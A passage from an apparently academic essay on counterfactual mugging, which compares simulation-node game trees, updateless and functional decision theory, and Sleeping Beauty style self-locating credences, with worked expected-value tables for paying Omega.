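This fits a general result that Piccione and Rubinstein prove. Without absentmindedness, some strategy that does not randomise is always at least as good as any behavioural strategy. But for any tree with absentmindedness, some payoffs make randomising strictly better. Such payoffs exist for the early-simulation tree, but Nesov's are not among them.

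The player can be called absentminded even though nobody in Nesov's story forgets anything, because imperfect recall need not involve a failing memory. The real player never had the copy's memories. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation, due to Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members act at different times on the same instructions. The member who acts second may not know what the first one did. Tewolde and colleagues similarly give simulated and real instances of one agent as a case of imperfect recall, because the real instance usually lacks what the simulated one knew.

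In Isbell's interpretation, the members of the organisation have the same interests. So if we treat the copy and the player as two members of an organisation, we have to assume that the copy cares about dollars that only the player can spend.

### Independent choices and copied choices

In a comment on Slepnev's post, Scott Garrabrant objected that the original version had passed over the important distinction between mixed and behavioural strategies. With a mixed strategy, the player randomises once, before the game begins, to pick a complete plan. If the plan is to pay, the player pays at every node in the information set. With a behavioural strategy, the player randomises separately each time, and so may pay at one node and refuse at another. Slepnev had assumed behavioural strategies, and Garrabrant thought that copies of an agent might not be able to use them.

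In his example, someone copies you and puts both copies in identical situations, where each must choose A or B. You win if the copies choose differently and lose if they choose the same. You always lose with a mixed strategy, but you can win half the time with a behavioural strategy. Garrabrant thought it was an empirical question which of these would happen. A deterministic computer program, for instance, gives the same output whenever it runs on the same input. If Omega simulates the program and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes the program won't choose, the program can never get the dollar without an outside source of randomness.

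Slepnev answered that it seems reasonable to let the absentminded driver toss a coin at each intersection. Garrabrant came to agree about the driver, saying that two nodes in an information set only have to look the same to the player and can differ in ways that make a coin land differently. But he maintained that deterministic agents and agents with a coin are different kinds, and that people should study both. Slepnev edited the post to state his assumption and said that the difference hardly matters in his other examples.

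In the mugging with one simulation, he is right that it makes no difference to the expected value. Suppose the player randomises once, planning to pay everywhere with probability *q* and to refuse everywhere otherwise. Paying everywhere is worth $4,950 and refusing everywhere is worth nothing, so the strategy is worth 4,950*q*, as before. This holds in both trees. Another commenter brought up Kuhn's theorem, by which mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent when a player has perfect recall. The result also follows from this theorem in the late-simulation tree, because the player has nothing to forget there.

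Independent randomising undermines Omega's reputation for reliable prediction. If the player and the copy each toss their own fair coin, they disagree half the time, and Omega learns nothing from the simulation about what the player will do. If the simulation also reproduced the player's coin toss, the copy would always agree with the player. A reliable Omega therefore needs either a copy of the player's randomness or a player who does not randomise and is simply going to pay or simply going to refuse.

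### Predictors that need more than one simulation

So far Omega has based the prize on one simulated decision. Some other predictors are harder to draw. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that Omega gives the prize on heads to a player who pays with probability *q*. The player's expected payoff is 5,000*F*(*q*) − 50*q*. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call a function like *F* a *dependence function* and ask when simulations can reproduce it.

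We can draw an imperfect Omega by adding a chance node after heads. Suppose Omega is right 90 per cent of the time about both payers and refusers, so that *F*(*q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*. Then Omega simulates the player with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it ignores the player and tosses a fair coin to decide on the prize. The strategy is worth 500 + 3,950*q*, so paying is still best. Cooper and colleagues do the same for a predictor in Newcomb's problem who is right 75 per cent of the time, using a simulation in half of the cases.

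Next, suppose that after heads Omega runs three simulations and gives the prize if at least two of them pay. Now

*F*(*q*) = *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*).

A player who always pays still expects $4,950, but one who refuses about once in 600 times expects roughly four cents more if each copy randomises independently. Refusing occasionally saves a little money on tails, and on heads the player still wins the prize if only one of the three copies refuses. The heads path now passes through the information set three times, and this time the absentmindedness does make randomising worthwhile. The advantage disappears with a mixed strategy, because all three copies refuse whenever the player would.

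Cooper and colleagues prove that a finite number of simulated decisions can reproduce a dependence function exactly when the function can be written as a polynomial in the action probabilities with no negative coefficients. Both of these functions meet this condition. If the polynomial has degree n, then n simulations are enough.

Some predictors fail the test. Suppose Omega reads the player's source code, works out *q* directly, and gives the prize to anyone who pays at least half of the time. The best strategy is then to pay exactly half of the time, which is worth $4,975. *F* jumps from 0 to 1 at *q* = ½, and polynomials are continuous, so no finite number of simulated decisions can reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues show how to approximate any continuous dependence function with more and more simulations, but their method does not extend to functions with jumps.

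Nesov's Omega is a thought experiment and does not have to be feasible. A real predictor might be unable to extract exact probabilities from an agent's code, even with full access to it, as Bell, Linsefors and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). It can always estimate them by sampling the agent's choices, and a predictor that does this responds smoothly to changes in the agent's policy. If a player always pays or always refuses, all these versions of Omega act alike, except the one that is right 90 per cent of the time. The number of simulations matters only for players who randomise.

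### Making the payoff depend on the policy

The simulation node makes the payoff on heads depend on the player's strategy. We can get the same result by dropping the rule that a payoff depends only on the path through a tree.

Fallenstein's *Simple Updateless Decision Theory*, the subject of *SUDT*, does this with tables. A problem consists of a set of possible worlds with prior probabilities, a set of situations in which the player might have to act, and the actions available in each situation. A policy chooses one action for every situation. An outcome function *o*(*w*, *π*) then gives the result of following policy *π* in world *w*, and a utility function *u* gives the value of that result. The theory recommends the policy with the highest value of

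Σ P(*w*) × *u*(*o*(*w*, *π*)),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds.

Nesov's problem has two worlds, heads and tails, each with probability one half. The player faces one situation, being asked for $100, and has two actions, paying and refusing, so there are two policies. The outcome function gives a payoff of $10,000 in the heads world and −$100 in the tails world for the policy of paying, and $0 in both worlds for the policy of refusing.

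Paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, and no copy of the player appears. Fallenstein's example has larger stakes. Omega asks the player to choose only when a coin lands on a side with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the survival of humanity depends on the choice or on Omega's prediction of it. One choice saves humanity in that rare case, and the other saves it in the other 999 cases. SUDT recommends the second choice even to a player who knows that the rare side came up.

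Slepnev describes his trees as equivalent to SUDT, and for policies that do not randomise the reason is simple. Any SUDT problem with finitely many worlds and situations can be drawn as a tree in which a chance node selects the world and is followed by a decision node for each situation in turn. Each path reveals the player's whole policy by the time it ends, so its leaf can carry whatever payoff the outcome function assigns. For the mugging, this gives the late-simulation tree. The extra node is needed only if the problem is drawn as a tree rather than written as a table.

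The table still requires the assumption that the result on heads depends on what the player would do on tails. It does not require an account of how Omega finds this out, which is an advantage because Nesov does not give one. Omega might run a simulation, study the player's brain or prove a theorem about the player's reasoning. But the table leaves out something the refuser thinks is important. As Fallenstein observes, it does not show that Omega only ever asks in one of the two worlds, so it is hard to see from the table why anyone would object to the answer.

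Fallenstein therefore argues for the assumption separately. In a world where Omega never asks, nobody experiences being asked, but the person who would have been asked still exists as an abstract computation whose result affects what Omega does. Fallenstein calls such an unconscious computation an *l-zombie*. The model no longer has a simulation node, but the argument for the model still attributes a choice to something other than the player Omega asks.

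A commenter on *SUDT* found another assumption in the utility function. If the player doesn't care about worlds they know they are not in, then after seeing tails they count every outcome on heads as equally good. The $10,000 then makes no difference, and SUDT recommends refusing. Fallenstein replied that the problem, not the decision theory, specifies what the player values, but granted that the point needed an answer. Changing the utilities in this way has the same effect here as updating on tails. However, the two methods differ when a player's decision determines whether the player exists. The changed utility function then needs a value for outcomes in which the player doesn't exist, and ordinary updating has no equivalent of that value.

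Game theorists have long had a similar way of describing games, called the *normal form*. It lists each player's complete strategies and what they are worth, and leaves out the order of events. Counterfactual mugging has only one player, so its normal form lists just two values, $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing. Both simulation trees reduce to this list if we set randomising aside. So does the game in which the player hears about Omega in advance and binds themselves before the toss.

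Whether this counts in favour of the normal form depends on one's view of the mugging. If these games differ only in unimportant details, one description for all of them is convenient, and anyone who would commit to paying should also pay. But people who would commit beforehand and refuse afterwards think that the player's knowledge at the time of choosing matters, so they will say that the normal form leaves out the point in dispute.

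*Newcomblike decision processes*, which Bell and colleagues introduced, keep that information. They extend a standard model of learning from rewards, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, and both rewards and movements depend on the state and the action. Here they may also depend directly on the agent's policy. For example, if other drivers know that a type of self-driving car is always cautious, they may cut in front of it more often. They respond to the car's policy rather than its current action, and they don't need to simulate it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses these processes to describe environments that contain predictors, markets and institutions.

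Counterfactual mugging needs two states, heads and tails, each with a probability of one half. In the tails state, paying has a reward of −100 and refusing has a reward of 0. In the heads state, the player's action doesn't affect the reward, which is 10,000 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, where *q* is the probability that the player's policy assigns to paying in the tails state. The policy's expected reward is 5,000*q* − 50*q* = 4,950*q*, the same as in the two trees with a simulation node.

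In the tails state, however, the act of paying is worth $100 less than refusing under every policy, including always paying. A policy is *ratifiable* if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it when comparing the acts available. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues prove that agents which learn the values of individual actions can settle only on ratifiable policies, provided they keep trying all the actions and come to estimate the values correctly. Such an agent, if it met Omega repeatedly, would not settle on paying, even though always paying would earn it an average of $4,950 each time.

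In the late-simulation tree, by contrast, the act of paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing, because the player may be the copy whose decision wins the prize. An agent that compares acts one at a time will therefore pay if it accepts the simulation node. If the tree has no simulation node and the payoff on heads simply depends on the policy, paying is still the best policy, but a player who knows that the coin landed tails loses $100 by paying.

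## May the simulated copy's choice be counted as the player's own?

The case for the simulation node depends on treating the copy's decision as the player's own. Someone who refuses to pay will say that the copy is a different person, or not a person at all.

### The argument from indistinguishability

Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* gave the basic argument for treating the simulation as a decision of the player's. One imagined Omega perfectly emulating their decision-making before it tosses the coin. Inside the emulation, Omega reports tails, explains the deal and asks for $100. If the emulated person pays, the real one has a good chance of $10,000. The commenter had "absolutely no way of knowing" whether they were the emulated person or the real one. Another commenter thought that paying might move money from a simulation that is about to end into the real world, multiplied many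 times over.

On this argument, the player's observations leave two possibilities open. Either the player is real, the coin landed tails and paying costs $100, or the player is a copy and paying causes Omega to award the prize on heads. In the second case paying has an ordinary causal effect, so a CDT agent who thinks that case likely enough can accept the argument. The agent doesn't have to care about worlds that aren't actual or disregard what they have observed.

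Cooper and colleagues credit the same idea, applied to Newcomb's problem, to several earlier writers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2005 and the statistician Radford Neal in 2006. Aaronson argues that a predictor good enough to foresee your decision in effect runs a second "you". In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a predictor can be right almost every time only by simulating people's thoughts. He combines this with functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulation is conscious and its experience is just like a real person's. Someone choosing between the boxes therefore doesn't know whether they are the real person or the simulation, and under CDT they should take one box.

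One reader of Nesov's post objected that you are the one handing over the $100, and your counterfactual self isn't deciding anything. But this assumes that the person hearing Omega's request is the real one, which is the question in dispute. Another reader went further and argued that being asked at all is strong evidence that you are simulated, because Omega has no reason to spend time asking you once it has simulated your answer. That conclusion is too strong for Nesov's problem, in which Omega always asks the real player after tails, whether or not it has simulated anyone.

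### Prediction without a copy

Omega may not need a copy. People often predict what a process will do without running it. If a program performs a million steps of arithmetic, ignores the result and returns 42, a programmer can learn the output from the last line without doing the arithmetic. Similarly, if every human who met Omega paid, Omega could predict payment just from knowing that the player was human.

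Less accurate predictors need a copy even less. Neal thinks people could already build a moderately good predictor for Newcomb's problem from statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age and grades. Such a predictor simulates no one, so nobody facing it could be a simulation, and he says they should take both boxes. Likewise, if Omega used statistics in counterfactual mugging and was right 60 per cent of the time, payers would still end up richer on average than refusers, but the indistinguishability argument would give no one a reason to pay.

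One reply is that the player can't tell from the inside whether a reliable Omega is running a detailed simulation of them or only reasoning about them in general terms. If they could tell, they could act differently in the two cases, and the general reasoning would give a different answer from the simulation. A good predictor has to rule this out, so its reasoning must produce whatever decision the player would make. Proponents compare the subject of such reasoning to a character in a story, who cannot notice being fictional.

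The reply shows that all reliable methods must agree about the player's choice, but not that anyone inside the general reasoning is wondering what to do. A character in a story doesn't notice that it is fictional because it has no experiences, so a player who is having experiences can rule out being such a character.

A person may be harder to predict by a shortcut than the program in the example. The program's million steps of arithmetic can be skipped because they never affect its output, whereas the player's deliberation produces the decision. A shortcut that never fails has to keep every part of that deliberation that could change the answer, which might be a large part of the player. Still, Omega only needs to know whether the player will pay, and predicting that may take much less detail, just as you can predict that a cannonball fired eastwards will land to the east without modelling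 much of its flight.

Cooper and colleagues mention a way to keep the node even if Omega runs no simulation. Perhaps whether an agent should identify with something depends only on how that thing functions or behaves. If Omega's prediction is bound to match the player's choice, the player could then treat it as an exact copy. They offer this tentatively, but their method takes it a long way. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her identical twin Theodora. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate, each time Theodora is asked, with probability

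1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as though she might be one of these simulations, even though her twin Theodora isn't simulating anyone.

The same device gives Nesov's player a simulation node whatever method Omega uses to predict. But the first argument for the node relied on the possibility that the player is inside a simulation and can't tell. If Omega predicts by proving a theorem, the player can't be in a simulation, and the node is a calculating device. Someone who uses it still has to explain why a player who is certain of being real should choose as if they weren't.

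### How alike must the two be?

Cooper and colleagues distinguish exact copies, which have all the same observations as the agent, from decision-theoretic copies, which act as the agent does in every relevant situation. Something can be indistinguishable from you without acting as you do. Suppose you have a double with all your experiences and memories, but someone has hidden a program in your head that will make you betray your partner in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever you conclude. Neither of you can tell by introspection which one you are, yet your double would be useless for predicting you. Something can also match your choice without having any experiences, as a correct proof that you will pay Omega does.

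Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* shows what can go wrong when someone else's choice counts as an agent's own merely because the two match. As he reads FDT, an agent considering an act must suppose that FDT recommends it, and therefore that everyone who has ever followed FDT in the same situation has done the same. In his example, a man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make his life miserable, but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore tells him to have children. A follower of CDT in his position remains childless and has a much better life.

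A commenter replied that the father can't have faced the same choice. The son has children because his own existence seems to depend on it, but the father has no comparable reason unless the grandfather also faced the choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that the son only needs some reason to believe that the choices were the same. Neither says how similar two people's situations must be before one person's reasoning determines what the other does, though the case depends on this.

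Identifying with Omega's copy is much easier to justify than identifying with the father. Omega makes the copy to find out what this player does when asked this question, and a copy that reasoned differently would fail at that purpose. The father only followed the same decision theory. His example therefore counts against identifying with everyone who follows the same theory, but one can accept that and still identify with an accurate simulation. Schwarz suggests a narrower supposition, that I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem, which need not settle what my father chose.

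Schwarz also rejects the idea that he might be someone's prediction. In reply to an argument that a person facing blackmail could be either real or hypothetical, he says he is sure that he is the real Schwarz and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He is entitled to be sure of that if the alternative is a hypothetical person, who never thinks anything, but a conscious simulation of Schwarz would be just as sure and would be wrong.

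### Is Omega honest with the copy?

If the player might be the copy, Omega's announcement of tails might be false. The node therefore removes the player's knowledge that the coin landed tails, which the player was supposed to have, and is hard to reconcile with the stipulation that Omega never lies. Nesov's postscript strengthens this objection by stating that "in all reality" Omega won't even consider handing over the $10,000.

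One might answer that Omega tells the copy the truth about a different coin, a simulated one that did land tails. Omega is then honest, but "the coin landed tails" now refers to the coin in the player's own world, whether that world is real or simulated. A player who doesn't know which world they are in still doesn't know how the coin that decides the prize landed.

Omega could also say, more carefully, that either it is simulating the player to find out their response or the coin really landed tails. This is true whether Omega is speaking to the copy or to the player, and it gives anyone who cares only about real money an ordinary reason to pay. But a refuser can agree to pay in this case and still refuse in Nesov's story, where Omega simply reports tails.

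The refuser can argue from Omega's honesty that there is no copy. If Omega never says anything false to anyone, it can't make its prediction by telling a conscious copy that the real coin landed tails when it landed heads. It must use some other method, so the player is real. To resist this, a defender of the node has to say that Omega's honesty covers only what it tells real people, which Nesov doesn't say. An Omega that predicts without a conscious copy avoids the difficulty, because it works out how the player would respond to a false report but never makes one.

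Newcomb's problem raises the same issue in a milder form. The predictor tells people that the boxes are already filled, which isn't true yet when a simulated person hears it. Among Neal's conditions for a proper Newcomb's problem is that people should have time to deliberate after the boxes are filled. He admits that the possibility of being simulated might seem to violate his conditions, and gives his advice for those who accept the scenario anyway.

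The simulation node is therefore hard to defend as an account of what Nesov wrote, because his player knows that the coin landed tails, which a player who might be the copy does not know. Someone who actually met a being like Omega would have no author to guarantee that it was honest with its simulations, and would have to judge for themselves whether they were a simulation.

### What does the copy want?

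The simulation trees assume that the copy cares about money that only the real player can spend. Whether the copy cares about that money depends on how we describe the player's self-interest.

Suppose that Anna wants the real Anna to have as much money as possible. Her copy has the same desire, so it gives up a simulated $100 to win the real Anna $10,000. Now suppose that Anna wants as much money as possible for whoever is having this very experience. Her copy then cares about its own simulated money and gains nothing by paying. Anna should then refuse whether she is the copy or the real player, so being unsure which she is doesn't change what she should do.

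The copy may also care about its own survival. Someone who believes that Omega will switch them off as soon as they answer might prefer to say nothing for as long as possible. Few people would give up their life so that someone exactly like them could have $10,000. The tree therefore has the right payoffs only if the copy is indifferent to its own survival or Omega lets it live on.

Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem also require that people not choose in order to affect what some other participant receives. If the simulated person counts as another participant, this condition removes their reason to take one box. The simulation argument therefore works only if the simulated person and the player count as the same participant, at least as far as money is concerned.

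A conscious player can't be an unconscious model, however well that model predicts them. A variant of the game helps to separate what the player might be from what decides the prize. Suppose Omega predicts your decision without creating a conscious copy of you. But whenever you play and the coin lands heads, your friend Bill makes a conscious copy of you and gives it exactly the experience of being asked for $100 after tails. Bill has no money, and Omega ignores him.

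If you know about Bill, you can't rule out being his copy of you, but a CDT agent should still refuse to pay. Paying loses $100 if you are the real player and achieves nothing if you are the copy. If you think these are equally likely, paying costs you $50 on average. So the causal argument for paying requires that the copy's choice affect the prize, not just that the copy be conscious and indistinguishable from you.

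| What might be choosing | Could the player be it? | Does the prize depend on its result? |
|---|---|---|
| Omega's conscious simulation | Yes | Yes |
| Omega's unconscious model, or a proof | No | Yes |
| Bill's conscious copy | Yes | No |

An EDT agent reacts to Bill differently. If the agent is his copy, the coin landed heads, and because Omega is never wrong, the agent's paying is conclusive evidence that the real player wins $10,000. With even odds, paying now looks worth $4,950. This is strange because an EDT agent who is sure that the coin landed tails refuses to pay, and Bill gives it a reason to pay only by making it unsure about the coin again, which makes no difference to Omega or the prize.

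Bill can do this without making any copies. Suppose that on heads he collects your winnings for you, then comes to you perfectly disguised as Omega and asks for $100. Afterwards he passes on whatever Omega gave him, and returns your $100 if you paid. Everyone here is real and conscious, and the money goes to the person who makes the choice. An EDT agent pays, since on heads paying means that Bill has $10,000 for it. A CDT agent refuses, since Omega has already decided what to give Bill. This version removes the worries about the copy's mind and motives, and the remaining disagreement between the two theories is the same as in Newcomb's problem.

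### One choice with two effects

So far the player has been either the copy, whose choice affects the prediction, or the real player, whose choice affects their own $100. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with another approach, in which the agent affects both at once. They find versions of it in the work of Gary Drescher, of the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Benjamin Levinstein, and of Yudkowsky and Soares. Roughly, the agent chooses the result of a computation, which determines both what the agent does and what the predictor expects.

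Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both will show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but it would make no sense to imagine one of them showing a different answer while the sum stayed the same. When two systems compute the same function, they say, the behaviour of both systems *subjunctively depends* on that function. A predictor with an accurate mental model of an agent is like the second calculator, so the agent in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind.

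The comments on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* include an engineering example. An aircraft has three identical autopilots, and a circuit follows whatever command at least two of them give. If an autopilot considers only the effects of its own output, it finds all commands equally good, because the other two will outvote it. It can steer the plane sensibly if it treats its decision as settling all three outputs. It also has to allow for the small chance that a cosmic ray has damaged one of the three, in which case their outputs may differ.

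Yudkowsky and Soares represent these links in a graph. In a CDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so the contents of box B stay the same when the agent imagines taking one box instead of two. FDT adds a node for the output of the agent's decision function, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. An FDT agent imagines changing that node, which changes both the act and the prediction.

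Counterfactual mugging can be drawn in the same way. One node stands for the output of the player's decision function when Omega reports tails and asks for $100. One arrow leads from this node to the player's action on tails, and another to Omega's prediction on heads. The coin has its own node, which the decision function doesn't affect. Setting the output to "pay" gives −$100 on tails and $10,000 on heads, while setting it to "refuse" gives nothing in either case.

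A player who uses the FDT graph can be certain of being real, but must not update on tails if they are to pay. It doesn't matter whether the prediction is conscious, whether Omega has told it the truth, or what it wants. If the player uses the simulation node instead, they can update on everything they observe and still pay, but they must doubt that they are real.

The two approaches are not always easy to separate. Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to an agent who sees a full box B in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The agent does not change its probabilities in response, but considers what its decision function outputs when it sees a full box. It reasons that the predictor is predicting the procedure it is now running, and that its body is "(maybe)" running that procedure too. If the procedure's output were to take both boxes, the predictor would probably have left box B empty,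 and the agent's body would never run the procedure. The agent therefore allows that its present reasoning may occur only in a prediction, which is close to wondering whether it is the copy.

It is also unclear which function the agent computes. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asked what to do if Omega said that, because of a quirk in your brain, you would have agreed beforehand to an unfavourable bet, and that you had now lost it. Someone replied that they wouldn't pay, because they cared what 2 + 2 really was, not what a physical calculator displayed. On this view, the relevant function is the one the player is trying to compute, without the quirks. But Omega predicts what the player would actually do, quirks included. If the two differ, choosing the ideal function's output doesn't settle Omega's prediction.

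### Who decides where the nodes go?

A refuser may suspect that people add a simulation node, or an arrow to the prediction, because they have already decided that the player should pay. A comment by Nesov on the alien-abduction version of *Counterfactual Mugging* supports this suspicion. He said that a suitable dependency graph can make a TDT agent agree with any UDT decision. In counterfactual mugging, the agent can be made to pay by modelling Omega in more detail as depending on the agent's decision. But he added that TDT doesn't reach this answer naturally, because somebody has to put in the extra dependence by hand.

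Another commenter asked to see the graph. Nesov replied that it could represent what the agent cares about, including the counterfactual world, rather than what is real. The commenter thought this uninteresting, since one can make any theory imitate another by changing what the agent values. The commenter asked for a natural example, but the exchange ended without one.

FDT faces a similar question. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an agent imagines acting differently, it should imagine changes in all and only the things that subjunctively depend on its decision procedure. But their formula takes the graph of these dependencies as an input, and they have no general method for constructing it.

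They do have reasons for leaving some arrows out. In their smoking lesion example, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, so smokers get cancer more often although smoking doesn't cause it. The lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision, so FDT draws no arrow from the decision to the cancer, and the agent smokes. Likewise, if a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

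It is harder to say what does follow from a different decision. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that if a function outputs "pay", the supposition that it outputs "refuse" is mathematically false. In ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, including both that Omega hands over the $10,000 and that it doesn't. He also asks whether the agent may assume that the function's outputs for other problems stay the same. If not, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. Without a theory that settles these questions, the person who draws the graph decides them case by case.

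In the same discussion of TDT, Nesov said that UDT improves on it because an agent can infer the dependencies from the definitions of its actions and utility, so they don't have to be supplied with the problem. But there are two kinds of UDT. Simple UDT starts from a list of possible histories in which someone has already marked every place where the agent decides. Slepnev's trees are of this kind. We can use them to work out what the player should do once the simulation node is included, but not to decide whether to include it.

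General UDT starts from a description of the world with no such marks. The description might be a program that computes an entire universe, or the first state of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. Computers somewhere in that world run the agent's program, and the agent has to work out which parts of the world depend on its output. In one proposal, the agent knows its own complete source code and tries to prove what would follow from each possible output.

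An agent that searches for its own code can still miss a simulation of itself. If Omega makes its prediction by running a program called T, whose code is identical to the agent's, the agent can find T by comparing code, even though it would overlook T if it recognised itself only by name. But comparing code won't help if Omega has encrypted the program or rewritten it to give the same answers by different steps. One response is for the agent to consider how much evidence a process's output gives about its own output, rather than whether the process is a copy. This also covers predictions that are not simulations, but it requires the agent to assign probabilities to mathematical statements whose truth it hasn't worked out, and nobody has a complete theory of how to do that.

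To answer the charge of rigging, a defender of the node needs a rule for placing nodes that is set before anyone calculates which policy is better. One candidate is to add a decision node wherever a process works out what the player would do if told certain things and the result affects a payoff. Omega's prediction, as Nesov describes it, meets this condition. The smoking lesion doesn't, and neither does a statistical predictor that looks only at people's ages. Bill's copy also fails, because its answer affects nothing.

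The rule would also give a node to No-mega, which works out whether the player would pay Omega and rewards those who wouldn't. That node makes refusing more attractive, so the rule isn't biased towards paying. But a refuser could accept the rule and still put the copy's node and the player's node in separate information sets, arguing that the player knows the coin landed tails. To justify a shared information set, the defender must add that the process is conscious and hears exactly what the player hears, or explain why a player who knows they are real should choose as if they didn't know that.

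## How likely should the player think it is that they are the simulation?

Suppose Omega predicts by running a conscious copy of the player, the player can't tell whether they are that copy, and the copy wants the real player to have the money. A CDT agent who accepts this must still assign a probability to being the copy before it can compare paying with refusing.

With Nesov's stakes, the player needs only a very rough estimate of the probability that they are the simulation. If Omega runs its simulation only after heads, a copy who pays wins $10,000 and a real player who pays loses $100, so paying is better if the probability of being the copy is above 1 in 101. With smaller prizes, the player needs a more precise estimate, and people disagree about how to calculate it.

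### Sleeping Beauty

A *self-locating belief* is the probability a person assigns to being in one of several positions she can't tell apart. The usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 paper. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? *Thirders* answer one third. They argue that if she learned the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, and if she learned it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. Both can be true only if the three possible wakings are equally probable. *Halvers* answer one half, arguing that Beauty knew on Sunday she would wake at least once,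 so waking tells her nothing new about the coin.

Counterfactual mugging has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty if Omega runs its simulation before the toss. Only the copy makes a decision on heads, while both the copy and the real player make one on tails. If Omega instead runs the simulation only after heads, there is one decision however the coin lands, so thirders and halvers agree.

### Generalised thirding

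*Generalised thirding* extends the thirder's answer to other problems. It gives each position a credence in proportion to the expected number of times the player occupies it. Cooper and colleagues, who trace the rule to Piccione and Rubinstein, write it as

P(*s*) = E[#(*s*)] / Σ E[#(*s′*)],

where #(*s*) is the number of times the player is in position *s*, E is the average over everything that chance and the player's own policy might bring about, and the sum runs over all the positions the player might be in.

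When Omega simulates only after heads, the player expects to be the copy half a time per game and the real player half a time per game. Each position therefore gets a credence of one half, and CDT values paying at

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

more than refusing.

The other arrangement is easier to analyse if we imagine that Omega tosses the coin first but keeps it covered until the simulation is over. This leaves the payoffs unchanged and splits the copy's position into two, one for heads and one for tails.

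| Position | Expected number of times per game | Credence | Effect of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, coin shows heads | ½ | 1/3 | +$10,000 |
| Copy, coin shows tails | ½ | 1/3 | $0 |
| Real player, coin shows tails | ½ | 1/3 | −$100 |

Paying is now worth (10,000 − 100)/3 = $3,300 more than refusing. The player is twice as likely to be the copy as to be real, but half the time the copy's decision has no effect.

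The ex ante value of paying is $4,950 in both arrangements, and $3,300 is that figure divided by 1.5, the expected number of decisions per game. Suppose a player who usually refuses changes one refusal in a million to a payment. The player makes 1.5 decisions per game, so about 1.5 decisions change in a million games. Generalised thirding weights each position by how often the player occupies it, so $3,300 is the average gain from one such change, and the total gain is 1.5 × $3,300 = $4,950. Tewolde and colleagues prove the general rule. If an act becomes slightly more probable throughout an information set, the ex ante value changes at a rate equal to the act's value under CDT and generalised thirding, multiplied by the expected number of visits to that set.

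The rule also applies when Omega is right only 90 per cent of the time and simulates the player in 80 per cent of heads cases. On average, the player is the copy 0.4 times per game and real 0.5 times, so their credence is 4/9 that they are the copy and 5/9 that they are real. With these credences, paying is worth about $4,389 more than refusing. This equals the ex ante difference of $3,950 divided by 0.9, the sum of the two frequencies.

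### What goes wrong with halving

If the prize is reduced to $60 in the game where Omega covers the coin, paying is a bad policy, worth ½ × 60 − ½ × 100 = −$20 ex ante. A thirder who follows CDT values paying at (60 − 100)/3 = −$13.33 and refuses.

A halver gives heads a probability of one half and divides the other half equally between the two positions on tails. If the halver follows CDT, paying seems to be worth

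½ × 60 − ¼ × 100 = +$5,

so the halver pays and loses $20 per game on average. The loss on tails is as likely as the prize on heads, but the halver gives it only half the weight, because on tails they might instead be the copy.

Halving does better with EDT. An EDT agent treats its present decision as evidence about every decision in the same information set, so it compares paying everywhere with refusing everywhere. Paying everywhere gains $60 on heads and costs $100 on tails. At even odds it is worth −$20, which is the ex ante value. A thirder who follows EDT has the opposite problem. EDT already accounts for both decisions on tails when it supposes that the player pays everywhere, and thirding then counts tails double because it contains two decisions. With a prize of $150, such a player turns down a good bet.

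| Value of paying | Prize of $60 | Prize of $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | −$20 | +$25 |
| CDT with thirding | −$13.33 | +$16.67 |
| CDT with halving | +$5 | +$50 |
| EDT with halving | −$20 | +$25 |
| EDT with thirding | −$46.67 | −$16.67 |

The CDT halver's answer can also depend on when Omega tosses the coin. If Omega tosses it after the simulation, the copy has only one position, and the halver gives it a credence of ¾. A copy who pays has an even chance of winning $60, so paying is worth ¾ × 30 − ¼ × 100 = −$2.50. The halver therefore refuses, although the change in timing affects nothing that matters to the player. With a prize of $80, this halver would pay whether the toss came before or after the simulation, at an average loss of $10. A halver could get back to +$5 by supposing that, if they are the copy, the coin will land heads with probability 2/3. That is a strange belief about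 a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, although Cooper and colleagues mention that one version of halving does lead to beliefs of this kind.

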